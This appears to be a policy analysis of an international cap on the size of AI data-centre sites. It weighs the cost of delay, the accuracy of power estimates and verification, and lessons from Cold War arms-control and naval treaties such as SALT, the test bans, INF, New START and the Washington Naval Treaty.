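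The factor of 1.4 is uncertain because both growth rates come from short series. Pilz and colleagues' data on leading systems since 2019 imply a factor of about 1.25 a year when performance is measured with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a 1 GW site would hold about 2.9 million H100e in 2030. Epoch AI's forecast for Hyperion, about 2.2 million H100e per gigawatt in January 2028, is closer to the higher rate, but Hyperion is only one site.

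Negotiators would have to lower a cap in watts by about 30 percent for each year of delay to keep the permitted computing capacity at today's level. A 1 GW cap would become 0.7 GW after one year and 0.24 GW after four. In the slow case, the record site at the end of 2030 would then be 27 times the cap, compared with 6.3 times if the cap stayed at 1 GW. The second ratio is lower only because a 1 GW cap would by then permit much more computing capacity than it does today.

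A cap set in H100e avoids this problem, but the largest site outgrows it faster. Colossus 2 has 1.5 times the capacity that a limit of 1 million H100e would allow. Even if power grew only 1.5-fold a year, computing capacity would grow about 2.15-fold, so each year of delay would more than double the ratio of the largest site to the limit. The largest site would be at about 3 times the limit at the end of 2027 and 32 times at the end of 2030.

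Neither unit measures improvements in algorithms. If the threefold yearly gain from algorithms and the improvement in chips both continued, a site held at 1 GW could, by the end of 2030, train models that would have needed more than 300 times its computing capacity at the end of 2026. Four years is a long time to extend either trend, and progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress in one step. Such gains would keep weakening a cap after governments signed it, so a fixed limit would need regular revision however early they agreed on it.

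### How much delay can outsiders see?

An error of a factor of 1.4, which about 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates stay within, is equivalent to

12 × ln 1.4 ÷ ln *g*

months of growth, which is about ten months in the slow case, six in the middle case and five in the fast case. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell from a single estimate whether a site is at the size expected today or the size expected half a year later.

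Errors in these estimates matter most when a site is close to the cap. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. New Carlisle, estimated at 1,037 MW, then has only about a 55 percent chance of exceeding 1 GW. Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, has about an 80 percent chance, and probably more because its owner has published figures for much of its equipment. Inspectors relying on such estimates would need one of at least 1.4 GW to be 90 percent sure that a site was over a 1 GW cap.

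When the largest site is near the cap, its excess over the cap is even less certain than its ratio to the cap. Colossus 2's true figure could plausibly be from 890 to 1,740 MW, so its excess over a 1 GW cap could be anything from zero to 0.74 GW, three times the central estimate of the excess. A few more years of growth would settle whether the largest site was over a 1 GW cap, but the owners would have built far more by then. Governments could find out much sooner by reading the electricity meters on site.

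### What waiting could buy

Delay could be worthwhile if it made the eventual agreement easier to verify. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later handle part of the inspection, but such methods are at an early stage. These devices would help a great deal in verifying a cap in H100e or a limit on training runs. But a government can already check its rivals' compliance with a cap in watts fairly well, using satellite images, permits and meters, so waiting for better technology would help little with that kind of cap.

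In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) offers a way to weigh the benefit of cheaper monitoring against the harm from growth in the stock of chips. Gan models a pause in frontier AI between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop developing more capable models, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. If the lagging country secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits two years to resume, it needs only 5.7 months, because it has more chips. The leader then has less time to respond, so preventing cheating takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than at least one country gains from the pause.

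In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to cooperate until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries instead commit to extra safety research that the other can verify, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan assumes what each government gains and what monitoring costs.

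The example still suggests that even a large improvement in monitoring justifies a delay of months rather than years. Suppose governments delay the pause until monitoring costs half as much, and that growth before signing shortens the agreement just as much as growth after it. Cheaper monitoring adds 12.9 months. The agreement could then last 25.8 months if governments waited six months, but only 19.8 if they waited a year, compared with 18.9 if they didn't wait. This goes beyond what the model covers, because the leading country would also be moving ahead before a pause.

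A cap on facility size wouldn't stop companies from adding chips, because they could keep adding them at sites below the limit. It would slow them only if building many smaller sites took longer than building a few large ones.

Waiting could also teach governments more about the risks. If a site's size turned out to have little to do with danger, they would avoid imposing a costly and useless rule. Companies and their customers would also keep the benefits of larger sites in the meantime. These are good reasons to be cautious about a strict cap, but weaker reasons to postpone a loose one, which imposes little burden until a site reaches it.

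Convincing evidence of danger might come from a system that is already dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which governments find such a system, shut it down and delete every copy. They take it as a warning and agree to restrict the size of training runs, which allows more time for safety research and for society to adapt. This depends on governments finding every copy. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping earlier, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections.

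Better verification is therefore a poor reason to delay a cap in watts set near the size of today's largest sites. The case for waiting to learn more about the risks is stronger, at least during 2027, because the record for site size should hardly change after February that year. That case weakens as the three campuses due in early 2028 near completion.

### Which costs can governments undo later?

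Chips are the most expensive part of a site, but their cost is the easiest to recover. Of the $234 billion of excess in the slow case at the end of 2030, about $160 billion is computing hardware and $75 billion is everything else. Owners can move the chips to smaller sites, or use them until they wear out and not replace them. The second option would leave the site over the limit for several years, which would in effect delay the cap further.

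Fast growth makes this kind of phase-out slower, because more of the chips are new. If a site grows by a factor of *g* each year and its owner doesn't replace old chips, a share of 1 − 1/*g* of its capacity is less than a year old, which is 33 percent in the slow case and 57 percent in the fast case.

Buildings, substations and power plants last much longer than chips. Other customers may want the power plants' electricity, but the empty halls are a bigger problem for the agreement. An owner with several gigawatts of powered and cooled halls could exceed the cap again soon after its government left the agreement, if it had the chips. Large cloud companies have installed their first racks of new chips in about a month. Governments could require owners to remove the cooling equipment, which satellites can usually see, but that would make a temporary limit much more expensive to lift.

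Delay also leaves more chips with small owners and in countries outside the agreement, and those chips are hard to collect later. Scher and colleagues' draft relies on intelligence agencies, sales records and whistleblowers to find them. Existing chips will eventually wear out, so this problem should shrink if governments control the supply of new ones.

The models that companies train during a delay would be its hardest effect to undo. One gigawatt of chips like those at Colossus 2, running at half their peak speed for a year, performs about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, enough to train about 70 models on the scale of Grok 4. The owner would use much of that capacity to serve customers, but a few large training runs would produce models that a later cap couldn't remove. By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>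 operations. Developers have published many of them for anyone to download, so Scher and colleagues don't think it's feasible to stop people from using them, and propose only to prevent large modifications to them.

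## Did states build up their forces while they negotiated limits on them?

The estimates of delay assume that owners build at the same pace whether or not governments are negotiating. But if owners expect a cap to exempt existing sites, negotiations give them a reason to build more before it takes effect.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept building and testing nuclear weapons during their Cold War arms talks. A government may build during talks because it hopes the treaty will let it keep what it has. It may want a bargaining chip to trade for a concession. Or it may just be carrying out plans it made before the talks. To tell these motives apart, one has to ask what each side would have built without talks.

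### SALT I and the warheads nobody counted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969 and led to two agreements in May 1972. One limited defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of each country's launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines for five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). The Interim Agreement didn't limit warheads, so a missile with three counted the same as a missile with one.

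That mattered because the United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, warheads that separate in flight and hit different targets. According to the Naval Submarine League, it first tested them in August 1968 and in 1970 began deploying the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads. The table combines warhead figures from Historical Statistics of the United States with the launcher count, which had not risen since 1967, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

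| Year | US missile launchers | Warheads for land-based missiles | Warheads for submarine missiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,096 | 1,630 | 2,726 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 1,726 | 3,276 | 5,002 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 2,251 | 5,477 | 7,728 |

The number of American missile warheads rose by 83 percent during the three years of talks and by another 54 percent in the five years after the agreement, with no additional launchers.

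The talks probably didn't cause this. President Lyndon Johnson had approved the MIRV programme in January 1965 (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). Time's *Busload of Megatons*, written before the Minuteman III entered service, describes a plan for 2,000 warheads on 500 Minuteman IIIs and 500 older Minuteman missiles with one warhead each. American briefing notes from May 1972, the *Special SALT BriefNotes*, put the planned Minuteman force at about 2,100 warheads, so the land-based programme had hardly changed.

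The programme still did much to shape the agreement. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted both sides to stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences, but President Richard Nixon forbade him to propose it. In April 1970 the White House offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded inspections on Soviet soil. Kieninger argues that Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger designed the offer so that Moscow would refuse. The Soviets countered with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no inspections. Each side proposed to allow the step it still needed, since the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviets hadn't begun.

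The chance to ban MIRVs didn't last long. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but nobody could count the warheads inside a deployed missile without inspecting it. Once the United States completed its tests in the summer of 1970, a test ban would have preserved its lead, so the Soviet Union had no reason to accept one.

The US lead in MIRVs was short. The Soviet Union began testing them in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. In May 1973, Kissinger asked Moscow to freeze MIRV tests on its land-based missiles while the United States kept the MIRVs it had already deployed, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, refused.

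Soviet leaders seem to have timed the SALT talks to suit a missile build-up that was already well under way. This gave them a better baseline without having to build extra missiles for the purpose. In 1964, when the Soviet Union was far behind, it rejected an American proposal for a freeze, and Kieninger writes that its leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had reached parity. Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT years, and the agreement then let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600, against 1,054 American ones.

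It's harder to know what they would have built without an agreement. According to the briefing notes, American negotiators stopped Soviet programmes that were under way, but the Soviets may not have intended to go beyond the numbers they already had.

### Was Safeguard a bargaining chip?

Safeguard, Nixon's planned missile defence system, is the most familiar example of a bargaining chip from SALT I. It survived in Congress by one vote in August 1969. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* describes two explanations of how it helped to produce the treaty limiting missile defences. One is that American spending on new weapons showed commitment and gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, and the other is that the United States could trade the system away. The association notes that these explanations conflict, because a government can't easily convince a rival that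 it's both determined to keep a weapon and ready to give it up.

The timing gives the trading explanation some support. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviets wanted to limit missile defences alone, which would have let them continue modernising their missiles. Kissinger turned down a separate deal in 1970 because he thought he would lose his leverage over Soviet missiles. In April 1971, Moscow agreed to discuss limits on offensive weapons before the two sides had completed a treaty on defences. Nixon had planned 12 Safeguard sites, and the final treaty allowed two. The United States operated one of them briefly and closed it because it wasn't worth the cost, so if Nixon did win the launcher freeze by limiting Safeguard, he gave up little in return.

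However, the Soviets already wanted to limit missile defences to avoid an expensive race. The Nixon administration also became attached to Safeguard, its bargaining chip. In January 1971, Kissinger headed off a complete ban by proposing that the United States keep three sites and the Soviet Union one. Kieninger thinks an earlier and broader agreement was within reach. On that view, keeping Safeguard secured limits on launchers but contributed to the failure to limit warheads.

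*The bargaining chip and SALT* (Bresler and Gray, 1977) was among the early studies of this question. More recently, *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025) argues for using bargaining chips in nuclear talks with Russia and China. The approach can fail when leaders value a weapon too much to trade it, as Nixon and Kissinger did with MIRVs. By 1974, Kissinger was privately considering whether to give up a new bomber or a new submarine programme, because the administration had little else to offer in exchange for limits on Soviet MIRVs.

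### Two rounds of tests before a ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Between then and the end of 1962, the two countries carried out well over 200 tests. The largest was a Soviet explosion of about 50 megatons in October 1961, more than three times as powerful as the largest American test, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017).

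The testing in the autumn of 1961 was probably not a rush to beat the treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Neither government could have known in 1961 that such a treaty was less than two years away. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes that the two sides had spent six years discussing a complete ban, stuck mainly on inspections, and began serious work on the limited version only in July 1963.

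A backlog of untested designs is a better explanation. Weapons laboratories had gone almost three years without tests, and the Berlin crisis had made both governments less willing to hold back. Without the talks, the governments would probably have carried out many of the same tests earlier and at a steadier pace. The tests may still have made the treaty easier to accept, because the laboratories had just gathered a great deal of data. The treaty also let both governments keep testing underground, which they did.

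The Threshold Test Ban gives much better evidence of a rush. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, but its limit of 150 kilotons on underground weapons tests took effect only at the end of March 1976. Timerbaev, who took part in the talks as a Soviet diplomat, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads. Between 1969 and 1973, the United States carried out seven tests above 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union 18. At those rates, the United States would have carried out two or three such tests in the 21 months before the limit took effect, and the Soviet Union about six.

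The United States tested at well above that pace. In the first three months of 1976 alone, it set off at least five devices far above 150 kilotons in Nevada, the last of them two weeks before the deadline. The American count for 1969 to 1973 comes from press reports and may be too low, but no plausible correction would raise the earlier pace to that of early 1976. Some of these tests would presumably have happened anyway, but without a deadline the United States would have had little reason to crowd them into one winter.

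The rush to test couldn't raise the limit, because the two leaders had fixed the number at the summit. The American military had wanted 600 kilotons, and Soviet agencies had wanted a quota that included one or two tests above a megaton. According to an American official's account in Timerbaev's article, Kissinger thought 600 was far too high, and the two sides settled on 200 before Nixon proposed 150 in Moscow. Negotiators then wrote the rest of the treaty in only about three weeks, which left little time for a buildup before the signing. The long wait after the signing gave the laboratories time to carry out tests that the treaty would soon prohibit.

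The treaty also left out explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because the Soviet Union wanted to continue its programme. Since a peaceful device can't be distinguished from a weapon, this exception could have undermined the limit. Negotiators took another year and a half to close it.

### The missiles in Europe

The strongest case that a build-up helped negotiations is the 1987 Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF). In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979, NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime. In 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Soviet leaders refused, and their negotiators walked out when the first American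 missiles arrived in November 1983.

Four years later, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to eliminate both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Moscow had accepted terms close to those it rejected in 1981, when the American missiles were only planned. NATO had also said from the beginning that it would give up the missiles for the right agreement, an offer Nixon never made for MIRVs.

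Gorbachev is the main reason to doubt that the missiles alone produced the treaty. He took office in 1985, wanted to spend less on the military and was far more willing than his predecessors to accept inspections. A smaller deal also seemed possible before any American missile arrived. In the summer of 1982, the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that would have left each side 75 launchers in Europe, but their governments rejected it.

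Without talks, NATO would still have had a military reason to answer the SS-20. But Western European governments faced mass protests against the new missiles, and some might not have accepted them without an offer to negotiate, so the talks may have helped make the build-up possible. The deployment probably helped turn a partial limit into complete elimination, though that required a Soviet leader who wanted a deal. The deployment also caused nuclear talks to break down for more than a year.

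### Why a lasting agreement can be slow to reach

Governments also have a reason to hold out for better terms, even if they build nothing extra. Political scientists had generally argued that governments cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepts that this expectation helps governments keep an agreement, but argues that it can make one harder to reach, because the longer a deal will last, the more each side gains by waiting for favourable terms.

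He models this as a war of attrition, in which each government waits for the other to give in. Let *D* be the yearly advantage of the better deal over the worse one, *K* the yearly loss from having no deal instead of the worse one, and *r* the rate at which a government discounts future benefits. Winning is then worth *D* ÷ *r* in total. For a government to be indifferent between giving in and waiting a little longer, the chance per year that the other side gives in must be

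*h* = *r* × *K* ÷ *D*

In Fearon's example, *K* is five times *D* and *r* is 10 percent, so *h* is 0.5 for each government and 1 for the two together. The chance of agreement within a year is

1 − e<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 63 percent

and the average wait is one year. If both governments cared more about the future and discounted it by only 5 percent, the chance would fall to 39 percent and the average wait would double to two years. For a cap on AI sites, that extra year would let the record site grow from 1.9 to 2.8 GW in the slow case. These figures describe the most wasteful outcome in the model, and others are quicker.

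Cold War negotiations fit the argument fairly well. In 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up its bargaining power for little in return. According to Fearon, disputes over which missiles to count and at what levels delayed SALT I more than fear of cheating did.

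Fearon doesn't claim to have proved the effect. He points out that a government's patience is hard to measure, and that technical complexity and domestic politics also slow talks down. Tingley also finds that repeated dealings can make cooperation worse, but notes that most experiments have stressed the opposite. The argument is most convincing where one side's position improves as it waits, as the Soviet Union's did in the 1960s.

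### What owners would do before a cap on AI sites

The tests of early 1976 are the closest parallel to what might happen if governments announced a cap that started later. But unlike a test, an exempt campus could keep running for decades, and it would become more valuable because competitors could no longer build anything as large.

How owners responded would depend on what counted as an existing site. If a permit or a foundation were enough, they could claim exemptions cheaply. Designs, permits and deposits for another gigawatt might cost about $0.7 billion, compared with $44 billion for the finished capacity. Owners would then probably apply for many permits and clear a lot of land, while the amount of power running would change much less.

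If the cap exempted only capacity already in operation, owners would have to finish construction before the deadline. Long waits for transformers and building work would make that hard to speed up. Weapons laboratories could hurry in 1976 because their devices were nearly ready. AI companies with nearly finished halls would be in the same position, and could buy chips sooner or move them in from smaller sites. A cutoff date in the past, such as the day talks began, would remove the reward for rushing.

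Governments might also encourage companies to build large sites as bargaining chips, but the sites would be awkward to trade away. The American government owned the missiles it destroyed under the INF Treaty, whereas companies own the AI sites, and they and their lenders would resist losing them or demand compensation.

The size of the largest site shows no sign that owners are rushing to build before a cap. Colossus 2 is slightly below the earlier growth trend, and construction plans point to slower growth up to mid-2028. Owners have had little reason to rush, since there is no public sign of negotiations over site size. If they did rush, it would show up in land purchases and permit applications much earlier than in operating power.

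If talks began, Epoch AI's existing forecasts would help to distinguish a rush to build before the cap from growth that companies had already planned. Even in the slow case, the size of the largest site doubles in 21 months, as long as the gap between the signing of the Threshold Test Ban and the start of its limit. Fast growth alone would therefore be weak evidence of a rush. A site well above the 2.26 GW expected in May 2028 would be stronger evidence, especially if its owner had enlarged the plans after talks began.

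## Why were treaty limits often set at or above existing forces, and did they still restrain?

A limit can be weak because owners rush to build before it starts or because negotiators set it high. In the autumn of 1972, American officials preparing for SALT II, the second round of talks with the Soviet Union, wanted a single ceiling on each country's combined total of long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, lists three options: 2,200, the American total at the time; 2,500, the Soviet total; and about 1,500, a deep cut for both.

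A limit at the Soviet level looked easiest to negotiate, since nobody would have had to destroy anything. A limit of 2,200 would have required the Soviet Union to give up some of its heaviest missiles, and Kissinger doubted it would do so while the United States gave up nothing. A limit of 1,500 needed more study before anyone could show it to the Soviets.

A high limit also lets unequal forces fit under one number, so negotiators don't have to agree on how much inequality is fair. In October 1974, Brezhnev proposed 2,400 launchers and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, with the extra 200 as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger saw no military objection. American plans called for only 1,976, and he thought reaching even 2,200 would be expensive and unnecessary. But he advised Ford to insist on equal numbers because of the likely reaction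 in Congress and among voters. The United States therefore bargained for the right to 200 more than Brezhnev had offered, though it had no plans to build them.

### Vladivostok and SALT II

Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that each side could have up to 2,400 launchers and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). The table compares these ceilings with American and Soviet forces. The 1979 figures come from data that the two governments exchanged when they signed SALT II, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979).

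| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers in 1972 | about 2,200 | about 2,500 |
| Planned (US) or projected by the CIA (Soviet) | 1,976 | about 2,600 |
| Vladivostok ceiling | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Launchers and bombers in June 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| SALT II limit from January 1981 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| MIRVed missiles in June 1979 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Vladivostok ceiling on MIRVed missiles | 1,320 | 1,320 |

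The main ceiling of 2,400 was 21 percent above what the United States planned to have, so it restrained the Americans very little. It was 8 percent below the CIA's projection of Soviet forces. According to *Meeting of the National Security Council* (Kissinger, 1975), the CIA expected in January 1975 that the Soviets would stay within the ceiling by deploying fewer mobile missiles, closing two complexes of old missile silos and retiring their Bison bombers.

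The limit on MIRVs mattered more, at least in forecasts. The CIA projected some 500 fewer Soviet MIRVed launchers with the limit than without it, but expected little difference before 1979. Kissinger remarked that the Soviets had "a long way to go to get to 1320", and in 1979 they had reached 57 percent of that number.

At a press conference, Ford said the ceilings were well below the forces that each side would otherwise have had. But he also treated them as a target. Asked whether the United States would build up to the limit, he said it had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling" (*The Department of State Bulletin*, 1974). He expected spending on strategic weapons to stay about the same, apart from inflation, until later talks lowered the ceilings.

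The agreement, as set out in the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, also allowed both sides to modernise and replace their weapons. It did not limit how much weight a missile could carry or how many warheads it could hold. The CIA's *Perceptions of the US-Soviet Strategic Balance* (1975) reports that West European commentators criticised the high MIRV ceiling for encouraging a race in weapon quality. The Defense Department's history argues that the SALT agreements made the arms race worse.

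SALT II, signed in June 1979, set a main ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 from January 1981, according to the treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The United States would have had to remove 33 launchers or bombers and the Soviet Union 254. An article published by CVCE, a European history archive, quotes the American negotiator Paul Warnke as pleased that the Soviet cut was more than ten percent of the Soviet total. An American official defending the treaty that year, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, said the United States would still need every increase it had planned, but would need many more without the treaty.

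The US Senate never approved SALT II, but according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, both governments observed it informally until the United States repudiated it in 1986. The Soviet Union didn't reduce its launchers and bombers to 2,250, as the treaty required. Data exchanged for START I, the next treaty, show that it had 2,500 in September 1990, almost exactly as many as in 1979. The CIA had projected growth to 2,600, which never happened. The ceiling may have prevented it, or the projection may have been too high. But the Soviet Union kept adding warheads, and by 1990 each side had more than 10,000 under START I's counting rules.

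### New START and its end

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set limits much closer to existing forces. Each side had until February 2018 to meet them. The table shows each side's forces when the treaty took effect in February 2011.

| What the treaty counts | Limit | United States, 2011 | Russia, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
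| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

Russia was already below two of the three limits. *Some New START data released* (2011) notes that it needed only to eliminate some launchers it wasn't using. The United States had more to remove, but much of that was easy to give up. Kristensen estimates in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that fewer than half of the 144 American bombers counted had nuclear missions. The rest counted only because they still had some of the equipment for such missions. The American total also included 50 retired missiles.

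Russia's later numbers are better evidence of restraint. It had 1,561 deployed warheads in autumn 2017, 235 fewer than a year earlier, according to *New START Data* (Kristensen, 2017). Its 2016 total was therefore about 1,796, well above both its starting point and the limit, which hadn't yet taken effect. Russia was replacing old missiles, which may account for part of the drop, but the deadline is the most natural explanation for such a large cut in the last full year before the limit applied.

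The treaty also let each side check the other's numbers. The two governments exchanged lists of the warheads on each missile and could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) describes how inspectors at a missile base could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as their number stayed visible. This was an improvement on START I, which assumed a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile. But New START counted a bomber as one warhead even if it could carry 16 to 20, so the true total could exceed the limit of 1,550.

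Inspections stopped during the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, but the limits still appear to have held. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites State Department findings that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, credits the legal limits with restraining a Russian build-up, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

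Both countries could have deployed more warheads quickly. The Federation estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines and up to 400 to its land-based missiles. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. If they also loaded nuclear weapons onto bombers, both deployed arsenals could nearly double. The treaty gave each government some assurance that the other wasn't expanding in this way.

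New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

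If Russia keeps to the same numbers without a treaty, it may have wanted those numbers anyway. But both countries had planned their new weapons for years on the assumption that the limits would last, so the treaty may have shaped what they now want. Finding out will take several years, because new missiles and submarines are slow to build.

### The naval treaty that scrapped ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that governments can agree on much deeper cuts. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building, or about to build, battleships and battlecruisers larger than almost anything afloat. When the conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American ships and proposed that Britain and Japan make large cuts too. Fifteen of the American ships were still under construction, and the United States had already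 spent about $330 million on them.

The final treaty was a little softer. Hughes had listed Japan's newly finished battleship *Mutsu* for scrapping, but Japan refused to give it up. The other two countries demanded compensation to keep the balance, so the United States finished two of its fifteen ships and Britain built two new ones. All three countries scrapped older ships in exchange. The United States converted another two of the fifteen into aircraft carriers and abandoned the other eleven.

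The treaty also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons, using a common definition of displacement that counted a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Only one capital ship in service exceeded the limit, Britain's 41,200-ton *Hood*, and the treaty let Britain keep it. But the limit did restrain the ships that navies were planning. The next American battleships would have been about 43,200 tons each and the next British battlecruisers over 48,000, so the limit was 19 to 28 percent below them.

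Most of the scrapping came from other parts of the treaty, which named the ships each country could keep and capped its total battleship tonnage. The totals for new construction were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Many Japanese naval officers resented the unequal limits. Japan demanded equality in 1934, didn't get it, and gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936.

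Britain, the United States and France kept the 35,000-ton limit in a new treaty in 1936. Early in 1938 they asked Japan to confirm that it wasn't building anything larger, and Japan refused. In June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons. Italy, which had signed the Washington treaty, was building battleships of over 40,000 tons while claiming 35,000, and there were no inspections to expose this.

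The 35,000-ton figure thus lasted 16 years, a long time for a limit on a technology that was still improving. The limit on cruisers, which are smaller warships, worked much less well. The treaty allowed 10,000 tons per ship, slightly more than the largest modern cruisers weighed, and didn't limit how many a country could build. All five navies then built cruisers of about 10,000 tons. Britain, Japan and the United States did not agree to limit the number of their heavy cruisers until 1930.

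### Do states comply because treaties require so little?

Some scholars had noted that governments obey most of their treaties without any threat of punishment, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, reply that governments mostly sign treaties they would find easy to obey. A good record of compliance therefore says little about whether treaties change behaviour. The better test is depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For a numerical ceiling, depth can be written as

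depth = 1 − limit ÷ level expected without the limit

and counts as zero if the limit is above the expected level.

By this measure, the Vladivostok ceiling on launchers had a depth of zero for the United States and 8 percent for the Soviet Union. The MIRV ceiling had a depth of about 27 percent for the Soviet Union, assuming that the CIA was right and that the Soviets would have filled it. The limit on battleship size had a depth of 19 to 28 percent.

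Downs and his colleagues add that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a state gains more by cheating when everyone else is giving up something valuable. The cases here fit this claim fairly well. New START required little of Russia, and Russia largely complied even after inspections stopped. The naval treaties required more and had no inspections, and there were both secret violations and an open departure.

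The argument's weak point is that nobody can observe what states would have built without a treaty. Forecasts may overstate an opponent's future forces, particularly when a president is trying to sell an agreement. A country's own plans may also overstate what it would have built. The 1921 building programmes look enormous, but Congress was already reluctant to pay for them, so Hughes may have given up ships that the United States would never have finished.

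A high ceiling also has benefits that depth doesn't measure. If each side can count the other's warheads, it has less reason to build against the worst case. A ceiling can also be a starting point for lower ones. The limit on launchers and bombers fell from 2,400 at Vladivostok to 2,250 in SALT II, 1,600 in START I and 800 in New START. The end of the Cold War probably explains more of that decline than the earlier ceilings, but the earlier agreements gave negotiators agreed categories and counting rules to work from.

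Downs and his colleagues are probably right that most of these limits changed existing forces very little. The limits that prevented the most growth were on things that were about to grow, such as battleship size or the number of MIRVed missiles. A ceiling on total launchers was much weaker because neither country needed many more launchers.

### How well does this apply to AI sites?

The size of the largest AI site is growing quickly, so a cap set above it could begin to restrain owners within a few years. A 2 GW limit would be 60 percent above today's largest site, so no one would have to switch anything off. But by the end of 2028 it would have a depth of about 29 percent, even in the slow case.

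A cap on AI sites would probably run into the *Mutsu* problem immediately. If a 2 GW cap exempted Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin because construction was well advanced, other owners would ask for concessions in return.

A facility cap is more like the rule on cruisers than the rule on battleships, because it limits the size of each unit but not the total. Owners could respond as the navies did, by building many sites just under the limit, and distributed training would make those sites more useful together. Governments would need something like the national tonnage limits to restrain total capacity, and those would be much harder to negotiate.

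Private ownership would add a legal step. Hughes could offer to scrap unfinished battleships because his government owned or had ordered them, but a government that agreed to cut back a company's campus would need a domestic law to do it.

AI sites also earn money from civilians. Ford could present a ceiling as a way to avoid higher military spending, since missiles earn nothing. A cap on AI sites would offer finance ministers no such saving, and it could cost them tax revenue. The loss would depend on whether owners could serve the same customers from smaller sites. If they could, governments would lose little revenue by accepting the cap, but it would also restrain owners less.

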